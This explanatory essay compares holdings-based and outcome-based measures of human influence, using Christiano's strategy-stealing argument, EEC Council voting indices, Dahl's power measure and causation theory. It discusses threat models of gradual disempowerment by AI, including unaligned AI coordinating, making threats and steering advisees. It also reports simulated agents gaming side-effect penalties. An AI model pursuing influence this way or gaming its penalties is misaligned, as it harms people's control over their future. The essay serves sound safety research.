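# Measuring human influence by control over outcomes rather than resources held

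## Influence as what people hold and as what they can change

Human influence is the extent to which people determine what happens in the world. There are two main ways to measure it. A holdings-based measure counts the resources people possess, such as wealth, votes or energy, usually as a share of the total. An outcome-based measure estimates how much events depend, or could depend, on people's choices. The two often agree, since a rich person can usually do more than a poor one. They differ when the person who owns a resource isn't the one who controls it, as when a trustee manages a child's trust fund.

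Advances in AI have made the difference between what people hold and what they can change matter in practice. If AI systems do much of the world's work, people might still own the companies and vote in elections, but this may not show whether humanity has kept its influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes how that influence could be lost, and includes a case in which humans stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that societies need to detect and quantify a slow loss of this kind. They say this is hard partly because many social systems have no external reference point for checking whether they still serve people. Some of the indicators they propose count economic flows, such as the AI share of GDP. Others come closer to counting control,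 such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Neither kind settles how to tell an AI system that extends people's abilities from one that displaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave this as an open research question. The worry has since reached general news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now.

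### The strategy-stealing argument

The best-known argument for measuring influence by resources held comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, whose aims people do not share, controls 1%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things that humans like. Christiano divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the 100 competitors can expect 1% of the total, so the humans together can expect 99%.

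Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and a fixed rule divides one unit of shares among the players without regard to their identities. An unknown fact may also affect the division. If 99 of 100 players form a coalition, each member can independently choose an action by the same method as the lone outsider, even if that method is random. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects 1/100 of the shares and the coalition expects 99/100, whatever the unknown fact is. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the shares, for any whole number k above 1.

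Minorities get no such guarantee. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the players who pick the most popular action split everything equally. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and 51 of the 100 players agree to choose one at random and all play it. Each of the other 49 has a one in a thousand chance of matching them, so the 49 together expect less than a thousandth of the total.

To copy an outsider's strategy, the coalition also has to know what the outsider is doing. In the real world, a good move depends on the agent's position, and Taylor notes that it is not obvious how to adapt another agent's plan to a different position.

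Christiano applies the argument to the real world through a premise he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Flexible influence is therefore an ability to affect outcomes, and resources are only a proxy for it. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, including unsolved alignment and threats that only one side can make. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Counting resources more carefully could not test that conclusion, because the test requires a separate measure of influence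 to compare them with.

### Resources, actors and outcomes

Political scientists met the same problem when they tried to rank states by power. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (Hart, 1976) sorts their attempts into control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. Analysts who take the resource approach add up resources such as population, armed forces and national product. Control over actors follows Robert Dahl's definition, in which A's power over B is A's ability to make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Control over events and outcomes does not require a second actor.

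Hart prefers control over events and outcomes for three reasons. It is the only one of the three approaches that allows for interdependence and collective action, it is more general than the other two, and its analysis has descriptive and normative advantages. His example of collective action is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. No member could raise the price of crude alone without losing buyers to cheaper exporters, but the members could raise it together. A list of what each country can make each other country do would not show this. Hart also thinks it is realistic to assume that actors value control over resources or other actors only for the outcomes it brings, since maintaining control without a purpose uses up a lot of resources, though he allows that a few may hoard anyway.

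The record of wars gives some support to his doubts about resources. Tellis and colleagues (2000), in RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, cite a study of conflicts between 1816 and 1976 in which the militarily stronger side won less than half the time. This evidence is limited because military strength is only one resource and the stronger side may have cared less about the dispute, but it shows that a count of resources can be a poor predictor of outcomes. Such counts can also change when the resources themselves have not. Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, points out that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 because statisticians revised how they calculated it, and no serious scholar concluded that the country had become almost twice as powerful. He calls it the "vehicle fallacy" to confuse power with the resources that produce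 it.

Tellis and colleagues nevertheless built their own framework on resources. Analysts can observe resources and compare them across countries, whereas outcomes are hard to attribute. If B does what A wanted, B may have changed its mind for its own reasons. This difficulty persists, and it is the main practical argument for measuring influence by resources held.

### A model with states, actions and bits

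Most formal outcome-based measures start from a Markov decision process, a model made of states, actions and transition probabilities. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and the horizon is how far into the future outcomes count. Textbook versions attach a reward to each step, which some measures of influence use and others leave out. When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions together. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a model of this many-agent kind, with one AI system and any number of humans.

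For example, suppose a resident owns one of ten equal flats in a centrally heated building. A panel in the flat has four settings (off, low, medium and high), which bring the flat to 14, 17, 20 or 23 degrees after an hour. The state is the temperature, the actions are the settings, and "low at night, medium by day" is a policy. If the panel works perfectly, every transition probability is 1 or 0. If the boiler fails one hour in ten, "high" leads to 23 degrees with probability 0.9 and to 14 degrees with probability 0.1.

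Control is usually measured in bits. A choice between two equally reliable outcomes counts as one bit, a choice among four as two, and a choice among k as log₂ k. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The logarithm means that the bits from independent choices add up. If the resident can also switch a lamp on or off, there are 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of heat and light, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, two for the heating and one for the lamp. A drawback is that going from 1,024 options to 512 loses one bit, the same as going from two options to one, even though the second change leaves the person with no choice.

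An automatic controller might then take over part of the heating. It might run the heating on low when the panel is set to "off" and on medium when it is set to "high", or it might hold the flat at 20 degrees whatever the panel setting.

| What the controller does | Temperatures the resident can choose | Control in bits | Share of the building owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the panel | 14, 17, 20, 23 | 2 | 10% |
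| Allows only the two middle temperatures | 17, 20 | 1 | 10% |
| Ignores the panel | 20 | 0 | 10% |

The resident's holdings stay the same in all three rows.

### Influence exercised and influence available

Suppose the resident likes 20 degrees and always leaves the panel on medium. The neighbour's panel is dead, and the controller keeps that flat at 20 degrees too. A year of temperature readings would look the same in both flats, and the temperature would not vary with anything either occupant did. Measured by that variation, both occupants exercise zero influence, even though the resident has two bits of influence available and the neighbour has none.

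Kitchen warns against the "exercise fallacy" of confusing power with its successful use. He notes that the United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. The opposite mistake is to credit people with power because they got what they wanted. If the neighbour also likes 20 degrees, the neighbour is lucky. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the work of the political theorist Keith Dowding, who defines "outcome power" as the ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. He treats it as a disposition, which stays the same even when a change in what other people want changes the actor's luck. Measuring someone's power therefore means asking what would happen if that person wanted something else. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally requires a measure of power to count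 steering and leave out luck.

The same difficulty arises with AI on a larger scale. A board of directors that accepts every recommendation from an AI system because the recommendations are good will have the same minutes as a board whose refusals would have no effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes having little influence at a given time from being permanently disempowered, which also requires that people have no realistic means of getting the influence back.

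Available influence depends on what people know as well as on what the machinery permits. Imagine that the panel works but has labels in a language the resident cannot read. The resident can still select any of the four temperatures, but pressing at random gives the intended one only a quarter of the time. Heitzig and Potham account for this by modelling how people behave when they have a given goal, with their limited knowledge and their expectations about others, but the measured influence then depends on whether the model is right.

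### Four choices behind every outcome-based measure

Anyone who builds an outcome-based measure has to decide whose choices count. Suppose a boiler runs only when two neighbours both switch it on. While one leaves it off, the other can't change the outcome and has zero bits of control. Together they can choose between heat and no heat, which is one bit. OPEC's members are in a similar position. Humanity's control therefore need not equal the sum of what each person controls alone. With AI, anyone building a measure also has to decide whether an assistant's choices count as its user's.

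A measure of influence also needs an alternative outcome to compare with the actual one. Setting the panel to medium makes a difference of six degrees if the alternative is "off", and no difference if the flat would have been at 20 degrees anyway.

The list of outcomes matters at least as much. If all that counts is whether the flat is above 18 degrees, the four settings give two outcomes and the resident's two bits shrink to one. The list can also be too fine. If the panel has a display with 64 colours and each colour counts as a separate outcome, the resident gains log₂ 64 = 6 bits, for a total of eight. If the controller then takes over the heating completely, the resident keeps six of the eight bits, or three quarters of the measured control, but can change only the colour of a screen. Ruling this out requires someone to decide first that heat matters and colour does not. *How Could AI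 Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly treats which forms of influence matter as partly a normative judgement.

The time horizon can also raise or lower the result. The resident has two bits of control over the temperature an hour from now, but if the controller returns every flat to 20 degrees at midnight, the evening choice has no effect on the next morning. A vote at the owners' annual meeting to replace the controller changes nothing within the hour but could change every temperature next winter. Many measures handle time with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome for each step of delay. At 0.9 per year, an outcome ten years away keeps about 35% of its weight, and one a hundred years away keeps less than 0.003%. The strategy-stealing argument is about the long-run future, but a measure with that discount would show almost no loss today even if people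 were certain to lose all control in a century.

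## When the same holdings give different control

In the heated flat, the resident lost control because a machine came between the panel and the radiators. Holdings and control can also differ when nobody interferes, because of the rule that turns resources into results. Voting is the clearest example, since anyone can count both the votes and the cases in which they change the result.

### The 1958 Council of Ministers

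The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members, whose ministers made decisions in a Council. When votes were weighted, Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. Luxembourg therefore held 5.9% of the 17 votes. Where the treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive body, twelve votes were enough to pass it.

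Luxembourg's one vote could matter only if the other members supplied exactly 11 of the 12 votes needed. Every other member had an even number of votes, so no combination of them could add up to 11, and Luxembourg could never change a result.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of control. A voter has a swing when, given the others' votes, the proposal passes if that voter says yes and fails if that voter says no. The index is one voter's swings divided by the swings of all the voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to Lionel Penrose, who proposed a closely related measure in 1946, and to the American jurist John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in 1965.

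For any member, the other five can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 ways. France has a swing when the others supply between 8 and 11 votes. This happens in ten ways, six with both Germany and Italy in favour and four with only one of them in favour. Belgium has a swing when the others supply 10 or 11 votes. This requires exactly two of the three large members and the Netherlands to be in favour, with or without Luxembourg, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 ways. The three large members therefore have 10 swings each, Belgium and the Netherlands have 6 each, and Luxembourg has none. The total is 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 0 = 42, which matches the Mathematics Democracy Institute's figure.

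| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings out of 32 | Banzhaf index | Index if 11 votes were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 11.1% |

If the quota had been one vote lower, Luxembourg would have had as much control as Belgium, despite having half as many votes. Holdings and control can also move in opposite directions. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 3.4% (2 out of 58), but its Banzhaf index rose from zero to 1.6%.

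Penrose's version of the measure also separates influence from luck. If all six members voted by tossing coins, Luxembourg would be on the winning side half the time, in 32 of the 64 possible divisions, despite having no influence. France would be on the winning side in 42 of them. Penrose doubled the success rate and subtracted one, which gives 0 for Luxembourg and 10/32 for France. France's figure equals the proportion of cases in which it has a swing.

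Luxembourg's zero applies only to decisions on a Commission proposal. For other weighted votes, the treaty required twelve votes from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy together had twelve votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. This gave Luxembourg one swing, as *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out.

The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which isn't true of real ministers' votes. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a country's actual influence depends on its diplomacy and on what the other members want. They present the index as measuring only the influence that comes from the voting rule, and as useful mainly for designing such rules. But they also cite some evidence that it is informative beyond that. Dennis Leech studied large companies with a few big shareholders and many tiny ones, and found that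 the big shareholders' Banzhaf indices matched experts' judgements of their real power much better than the main rival index did.

### Why resources convert unevenly into outcomes

Luxembourg was powerless because of a threshold. Votes that can never help to complete a majority have no effect, however many a member holds. In a company where a simple majority decides everything and one person owns 51% of the shares, the owner of the other 49% controls no decision. Changing the threshold can also change everyone's control without changing anyone's share of the votes. Suppose three people have one vote each. Each has a swing half the time under majority rule, when the other two disagree, but only a quarter of the time under unanimity, when the other two both vote yes. Each person's Banzhaf index is one third under both rules, so it doesn't show that they are twice as likely to decide the result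 under majority rule.

Another reason is that most resources work only for some purposes. A resource is fungible if its owner can readily exchange it for another or use it for something else. Money is highly fungible. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin points out that the same money can buy food, clothing, transport or fire insurance. Political resources are much less fungible, he argues in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). The owner of an oil field can convert it into a factory without much trouble, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily convert that ability into leadership of the Third World. Some resources even become liabilities, as when nuclear weapons make it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General.

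Baldwin uses this to explain why apparently strong countries so often fail to get their way. The usual explanation is that they had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. He prefers to say that such a country "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He objects that the usual explanation protects analysts from ever being wrong, since they can always blame a bad forecast on weak leaders. He also criticises a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, that adds up scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplies the total by a score for strategy and will. It gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units of power and the United States 35. Baldwin complains that these figures hardly indicate whom each country could influence, or to do what. He proposes that analysts assume a resource works only in particular situations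 until they find evidence that it works more widely. He accepts that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats are useful in most situations.

What a resource can achieve also depends on the alternatives other people have. Baldwin measures a country's dependence on imported oil by what it would lose by going without, rather than by what it pays. Two exporters with equal reserves may have very different influence if one sells to a country with many other suppliers and the other to a country with none. A country that applies economic pressure can also lose influence without losing wealth, if its target finds a new trading partner. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* gives examples of countries that escaped pressure this way. Iceland moved trade from Britain to the Soviet Union in 1953, and Albania from the Soviet Union to China in 1961.

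The ability to act together can change control without changing anyone's resources. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had close economic ties and a history of taking common positions. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* works out what would happen if the three chose a position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Luxembourg would go from never deciding the result to deciding it in 6 of 32 cases, because it could settle the bloc's position when the other two disagreed. Belgium and the Netherlands would each stay at 6, and the three large members would each rise from 10 to 12. Lowering the Council's quota to 11 would give the same figures.

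### Control without holdings

An agent can also have control without owning any of the resource being measured. For example, a competition authority that must approve a merger between two companies can stop it, even though the authority owns no shares in either.

The Commission had no votes in the Council, but where the treaty required a Commission proposal, the Council could not act until it had one. Twelve votes were enough to accept the proposal, whereas Article 149 required unanimity to amend it. The Commission could therefore choose a version that twelve votes would support, even if most members preferred a different one. The unanimity rule also gave Luxembourg some control. Its vote could never decide whether a proposal passed, but Luxembourg could block any amendment by voting against it.

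A veto gives only limited control. The competition authority, for example, can stop a merger but can't make two companies merge. The sociologist James Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it, a distinction that Felsenthal and Machover recommend for the Council. Under the twelve-vote rule, a proposal passed in only 14 of the 64 ways the members could vote. France could have blocked it in 10 of those 14, or 71%, by switching its vote. Of the 50 ways in which the proposal failed, France could have changed the result in only 10, or 20%, so a single measure of its control would hide how much of that control was the power to block.

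Members can acquire a veto without any change to the formal rules. In 1965 France boycotted Council meetings. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister and the Council's president at the time, proposed a compromise under which members would keep negotiating until they found a solution acceptable to all whenever a decision threatened a member's vital national interests. This gave every country an informal veto, though each had the same votes as before.

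### How strategy-stealing can fail

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that equal resources can bring equal influence over the long-run future. The Council is a small example of how that assumption can fail. Christiano imagines a similar case, a parliament whose obscure rules let people advance one set of values through manoeuvres that others cannot copy. He lists eleven possible failures of the argument, most of which are more general reasons why two groups with the same resources might have different influence. A commenter on his post sorted most of them into three groups: some goals make influence easier to gather, the competition is not zero-sum, and people want things other than influence.

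Christiano thinks the most important way equal holdings could give unequal control is that engineers might be able to build capable AI systems only if the systems have certain goals. If every capable system ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, spending money on AI would help only someone who wanted paperclips. Similarly, large organisations may be better at pursuing short-term metrics than subtler goals. It may also be easier to persuade people of simple ideologies than of complicated values, so equal spending on persuasion would win more converts for the simple ideologies. And AI systems with explicit goals might find it easier than people do to agree on a compromise and act as one group. If unaligned systems with 1% of resources did this, the people with the other 99% might be unable to form 99 equally united groups. Christiano expects people to manage this last problem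 fairly well, for example by holding lotteries that concentrate their influence.

The second group includes threats and recklessness. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would be threatening to destroy what it already has. The minority effectively has a veto despite its small share of resources. Agents who don't mind risking extinction can also use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano is less worried about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. The commenter adds that small groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods such as a lower risk of extinction, although they benefit as much as everyone else.

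Threats matter here because Taylor's proof is about dividing a fixed total. Felsenthal and Machover draw a related distinction between voting power as an expected share of a fixed prize and voting power as influence over whether a bill passes. The Shapley–Shubik index, the main rival of the Banzhaf index, measures the expected share. Coleman objected that a vote usually commits everyone to an action rather than giving the winners something to divide. Christiano himself doubts that powerful agents will each get part of the universe to use as they like. If they decide jointly instead, the decision rules could matter as much as the resources each side brings.

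The third group comes from what people want besides long-run influence. They want to stay alive, so an AI system that doesn't need a living planet could threaten them with an engineered plague. They want to keep talking to one another, which gives others a chance to manipulate them. They also want to spend some of their resources on enjoying life now. If unaligned AI with 1% of resources invests everything in the future and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, which a majority might offset by taxing savers.

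Two of the eleven do not fit the grouping. One is that values change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble could leave land to his descendants but could not make them share his aims. Christiano considers this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but worries less about it because he is inclined to let later generations decide for themselves. The other is that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, where influence might work differently, though he sees no particular reason to expect strategy-stealing to fail there.

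In the discussion under the post, Christiano added another possible failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seems a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people may also fail to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended the list. His main addition is what he calls locust-like values, which consist only of growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which an agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would not do. Carlsmith also suggests that agents who refuse to lie or steal could lose to agents who are willing to, and that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that good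 agents would reject. Agents might also gain an advantage by not caring whether their successors share their values, or by not stopping to reflect, even if this leads them to make mistakes by their own standards.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from competition that leaves everyone worse off. An arms race between equals can waste a great deal without changing their relative influence. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to agree to limits. An agent that values growth or weapons for their own sake has no such reason, and any advantage it has over its rivals can keep growing.

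How much locust-like agents would gain depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have it, and so expects unrestrained competition with locusts to lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims on the subject. The commenter also warns that a race to launch space probes could penalise people who want to think first, and that an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state.

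These sizes are all guesses, and not every departure from equality would hurt people. AI systems could be vulnerable too, because they rely on complex infrastructure. Christiano also notes that a large coalition can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. A majority could then have more than its proportional share of influence, just as the owner of 51% of a company can decide everything.

### The case for counting holdings

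Resources are much easier to observe than control. Article 148 gave Luxembourg one vote out of 17, but whether Luxembourg was powerless depends on the type of decision, how closely it worked with its neighbours and the definition of power. Researchers were still discussing the question sixty years later. Felsenthal and Machover say that data on how voters influence each other are rarely accurate enough to measure actual voting power reliably. They also note that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices often give similar values but can behave quite differently.

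Holdings such as money or votes can also be added across people, which makes it easy to state what share a group holds and to check whether it has changed. People's chances of deciding a result generally can't be added this way.

Holdings often predict control reasonably well. Even in 1958, every member's Banzhaf index except Luxembourg's was within three percentage points of its share of the votes. By 1995, when the Council had fifteen members, the two figures were within half a point of each other for every member. Germany had 11.5% of the votes and an index of 11.2%, and Luxembourg had 2.3% on both measures. The other fourteen members can vote in 16,384 ways, so an arithmetic gap like the one that kept Luxembourg from ever deciding a vote in 1958 matters less. However, only the relative shares agree. Germany's chance of deciding a given vote, if every member voted by coin toss, fell from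 31% in 1958 to 11% in 1995.

Money is a better proxy for influence than most resources because it is so fungible. Christiano treats strategy-stealing as a plausible default for a similar reason. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does, and the money goes into a different account.

People's shares of a resource and their shares of control over outcomes should be similar when outcomes change roughly in proportion to the amount of the resource used, and the resource works equally well for whatever its owners want. The owners must also direct it themselves and be about equally willing to use it and able to coordinate, and nobody outside the group being measured can have a veto. Household spending on ordinary goods in a large market comes close to meeting these conditions. A household with twice as much to spend can buy about twice as many groceries, whatever it likes to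 eat. Its money is a much poorer guide to its control over whether the town builds a new road.

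## The baseline: what would have happened otherwise

To find out how much control someone has over whether a town builds a new road, one has to know what the town would have done otherwise. Robert Dahl, whose definition of power depends on this comparison, turned it into a number for A's power over B in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He takes the probability that B does something when A acts (p₁) and subtracts the probability that B does it when A does not act (p₂):

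M = p₁ − p₂

For example, if the council builds the road with probability 0.8 after a residents' association campaigns for it and 0.3 without a campaign, the association's power over this decision is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the probability unchanged, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

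M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which always makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home. M is then −1. A father who knows this has as much control as one whose son always obeys, because he can keep the boy at home by not asking.

Dahl adds that A must act before B responds, and that there must be some connection between them. If a company's president announces only policies that the head of sales has already suggested, the timing indicates that the head of sales is in charge. But these conditions don't fully separate influence from correlation. If the association campaigns only when it hears that the council already favours the road, roads will follow campaigns even if no councillor notices the campaigns. The subtraction measures influence only when p₁ and p₂ describe the same situation with and without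 A's action.

### From one event to many outcomes

The council may have more than two options. Suppose it can build the road, add a bus lane to the existing one, or leave things as they are.

| Outcome | Probability with a campaign | Probability without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Bus lane | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| No change | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 |

Total variation distance combines these differences into one number. It is half the sum of their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs:

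TV = ½ × (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.55) = 0.55

This is also the largest value Dahl's measure can take for any event made up of these outcomes. The event that gives this value here is the council building something, which has probability 0.95 with a campaign and 0.40 without one. Total variation distance is 0 if the action changes no probabilities, and 1 if every outcome possible with the action is impossible without it.

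*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses this distance to measure an AI adviser's power, which it defines as the furthest the adviser's messages could move events from the course they would take if the person behaved as usual. If the person follows the advice a fifth of the time, the adviser can shift the probabilities at any single step by at most 0.2, but small shifts can add up to a large effect over many decisions.

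Total variation distance has no direction, and it treats all outcomes as equally different. Moving half the probability from "no change" to a bus lane counts as much as moving it to a motorway. It can also make trivial actions look powerful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many real environments are chaotic, so even a small action leads to a very different detailed future. For an observer who could predict the weather perfectly, someone's decision to drive to work could eventually produce a distance of 1, the same as a declaration of war. Grouping similar outcomes helps, but Lindner and colleagues note that chaotic effects can also show up in broad categories such as the weather.

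### Different meanings of doing nothing

The value of p₂ depends on what it means for A not to act. Researchers studying the side effects of AI systems have examined this closely. They want a system to do its task without causing unnecessary damage, so they penalise it for making the world different from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines on simple simulated agents. Some of its penalties depended on how many states the agent could no longer reach, which is roughly a count of lost options.

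Using the starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, holds the agent responsible for changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only had to walk to a goal. An agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is ideal, agents with this kind of penalty scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

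The agents behaved almost ideally in this test when the baseline was what would have happened if they had done nothing from the start. But that baseline caused a different problem when the belt carried a vase that would break at the end. The agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

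Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. However, this step-by-step baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break a moment later whether or not the agent does anything more. Researchers can correct for this by predicting two futures at the moment of the drop, one with the drop and one without, and assuming the agent does nothing afterwards in either.

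Even with this correction, the two inaction baselines can lead to opposite decisions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has already accelerated towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Running the light does terrible harm compared with never having set off, but makes no difference compared with doing nothing at that moment, because the car would have kept going anyway.

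The choice of baseline can even change whether an effect counts as good or bad. In a variation on this case, the driver brakes gently, which gives the pedestrian a 70% chance of survival. The driver could instead have braked hard, which would certainly have saved the pedestrian, or kept going, which would certainly have killed them.

| Baseline | What happens in the baseline | Chance of survival in the baseline | Effect of braking gently |
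|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | The car never sets off | 100% | −30 points |
| Inaction at the last step | The car keeps going | 0% | +70 points |
| Usual behaviour | The driver brakes hard nine times in ten, and gently otherwise | 97% | −27 points |
| Random choice | The driver picks one of the three options at random | 57% | +13 points |

Each of these figures is calculated correctly. The −30 is the effect of the whole journey, and the +70 is the effect of the last decision.

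Usual behaviour is a natural baseline when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI system driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee inside the car seems harmless by comparison. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design a safe default policy for a particular task, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Using someone's usual behaviour as the baseline also means that their habits have no measured effect, even if a driver's habit of braking hard saves someone's life.

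A person's usual behaviour can also change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* keeps the person's original behaviour as the baseline, and lists as a limitation that unaided skills can fade with disuse. After years of following a navigation app, a driver may get lost without it. The app is then a great help compared with the driver's present skills, even though it may be no better than the driver's old ones.

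A random baseline avoids having to define either inaction or normal behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained AI assistant with one that acts at random. In one of its simulations, a box traps a bystander in a corner. An assistant that leaves the box there counts as disempowering the bystander, because a random assistant would sometimes move it. If the baseline were doing nothing, leaving the box in place would have no effect. But a random baseline depends on how one lists the possible actions. If the driver had three ways to brake hard and each counted as a separate option, the random baseline would rise to 74% and the effect of braking gently would change from +13 points to −4.

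The same choices arise in measuring human influence over a world that AI systems largely run. Suppose the owners of a company install an AI system to manage it and never intervene again. If the baseline is that they had never acted, everything the system does is an effect of their decision to install it, but they have had no influence since then if the baseline is inaction at each step. For humanity as a whole, inaction from now on is a poor baseline. If everyone stopped acting today, harvests would fail and most businesses would close, so people would appear to have a large effect even if they had lost control of every important decision.

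### When an AI system would have decided the same way

Baldwin reports that political scientists came to treat power as a kind of causation, partly because this let them use general methods for studying causes. One such method is the but-for test, which lawyers use to ask whether an outcome would have happened without a particular act. Dahl's subtraction is a probabilistic version of this test. Both have trouble with overdetermination, where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

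Suppose a bank pays out a loan if either a loan officer or an AI system approves it, and both do. If either one had refused, the bank would still have paid because the other approved. According to the but-for test, neither approval caused the payment, even though the bank would not have paid without at least one of them.

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair that varies the background conditions. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the circumstances. If the AI system had refused the loan, the outcome would have depended on the officer's decision, so the officer's approval is a cause. The AI system's approval is a cause for the same reason.

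The difficulty is deciding which changes to permit. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw should count as a cause, but both count if one may imagine the other throw away when testing each. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions dealt with this by adding conditions, but other researchers kept finding counterexamples. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. It lets one hold facts as they actually were while imagining the act away, but allows no changes to the background.

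The bank would be in a similar situation if the officer approved the loan at ten in the morning and the AI system was due to approve any application still open at noon. The AI system never approved this loan, because the officer had already approved it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the officer's approval, the bank does not pay. The officer's approval is therefore a cause of the payment, while the AI system's readiness to approve is not, because the officer's approval was enough without it.

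When the officer and the AI system approve the loan at the same moment, the two approvals together are the cause under the 2015 version, and neither is a cause by itself. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started alone. Researchers can then divide the responsibility, as in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), which assigns one half to each of two sufficient causes of a fire. By the same rule, if three more AI systems had also approved the loan, the officer's responsibility would fall from a half to a fifth.

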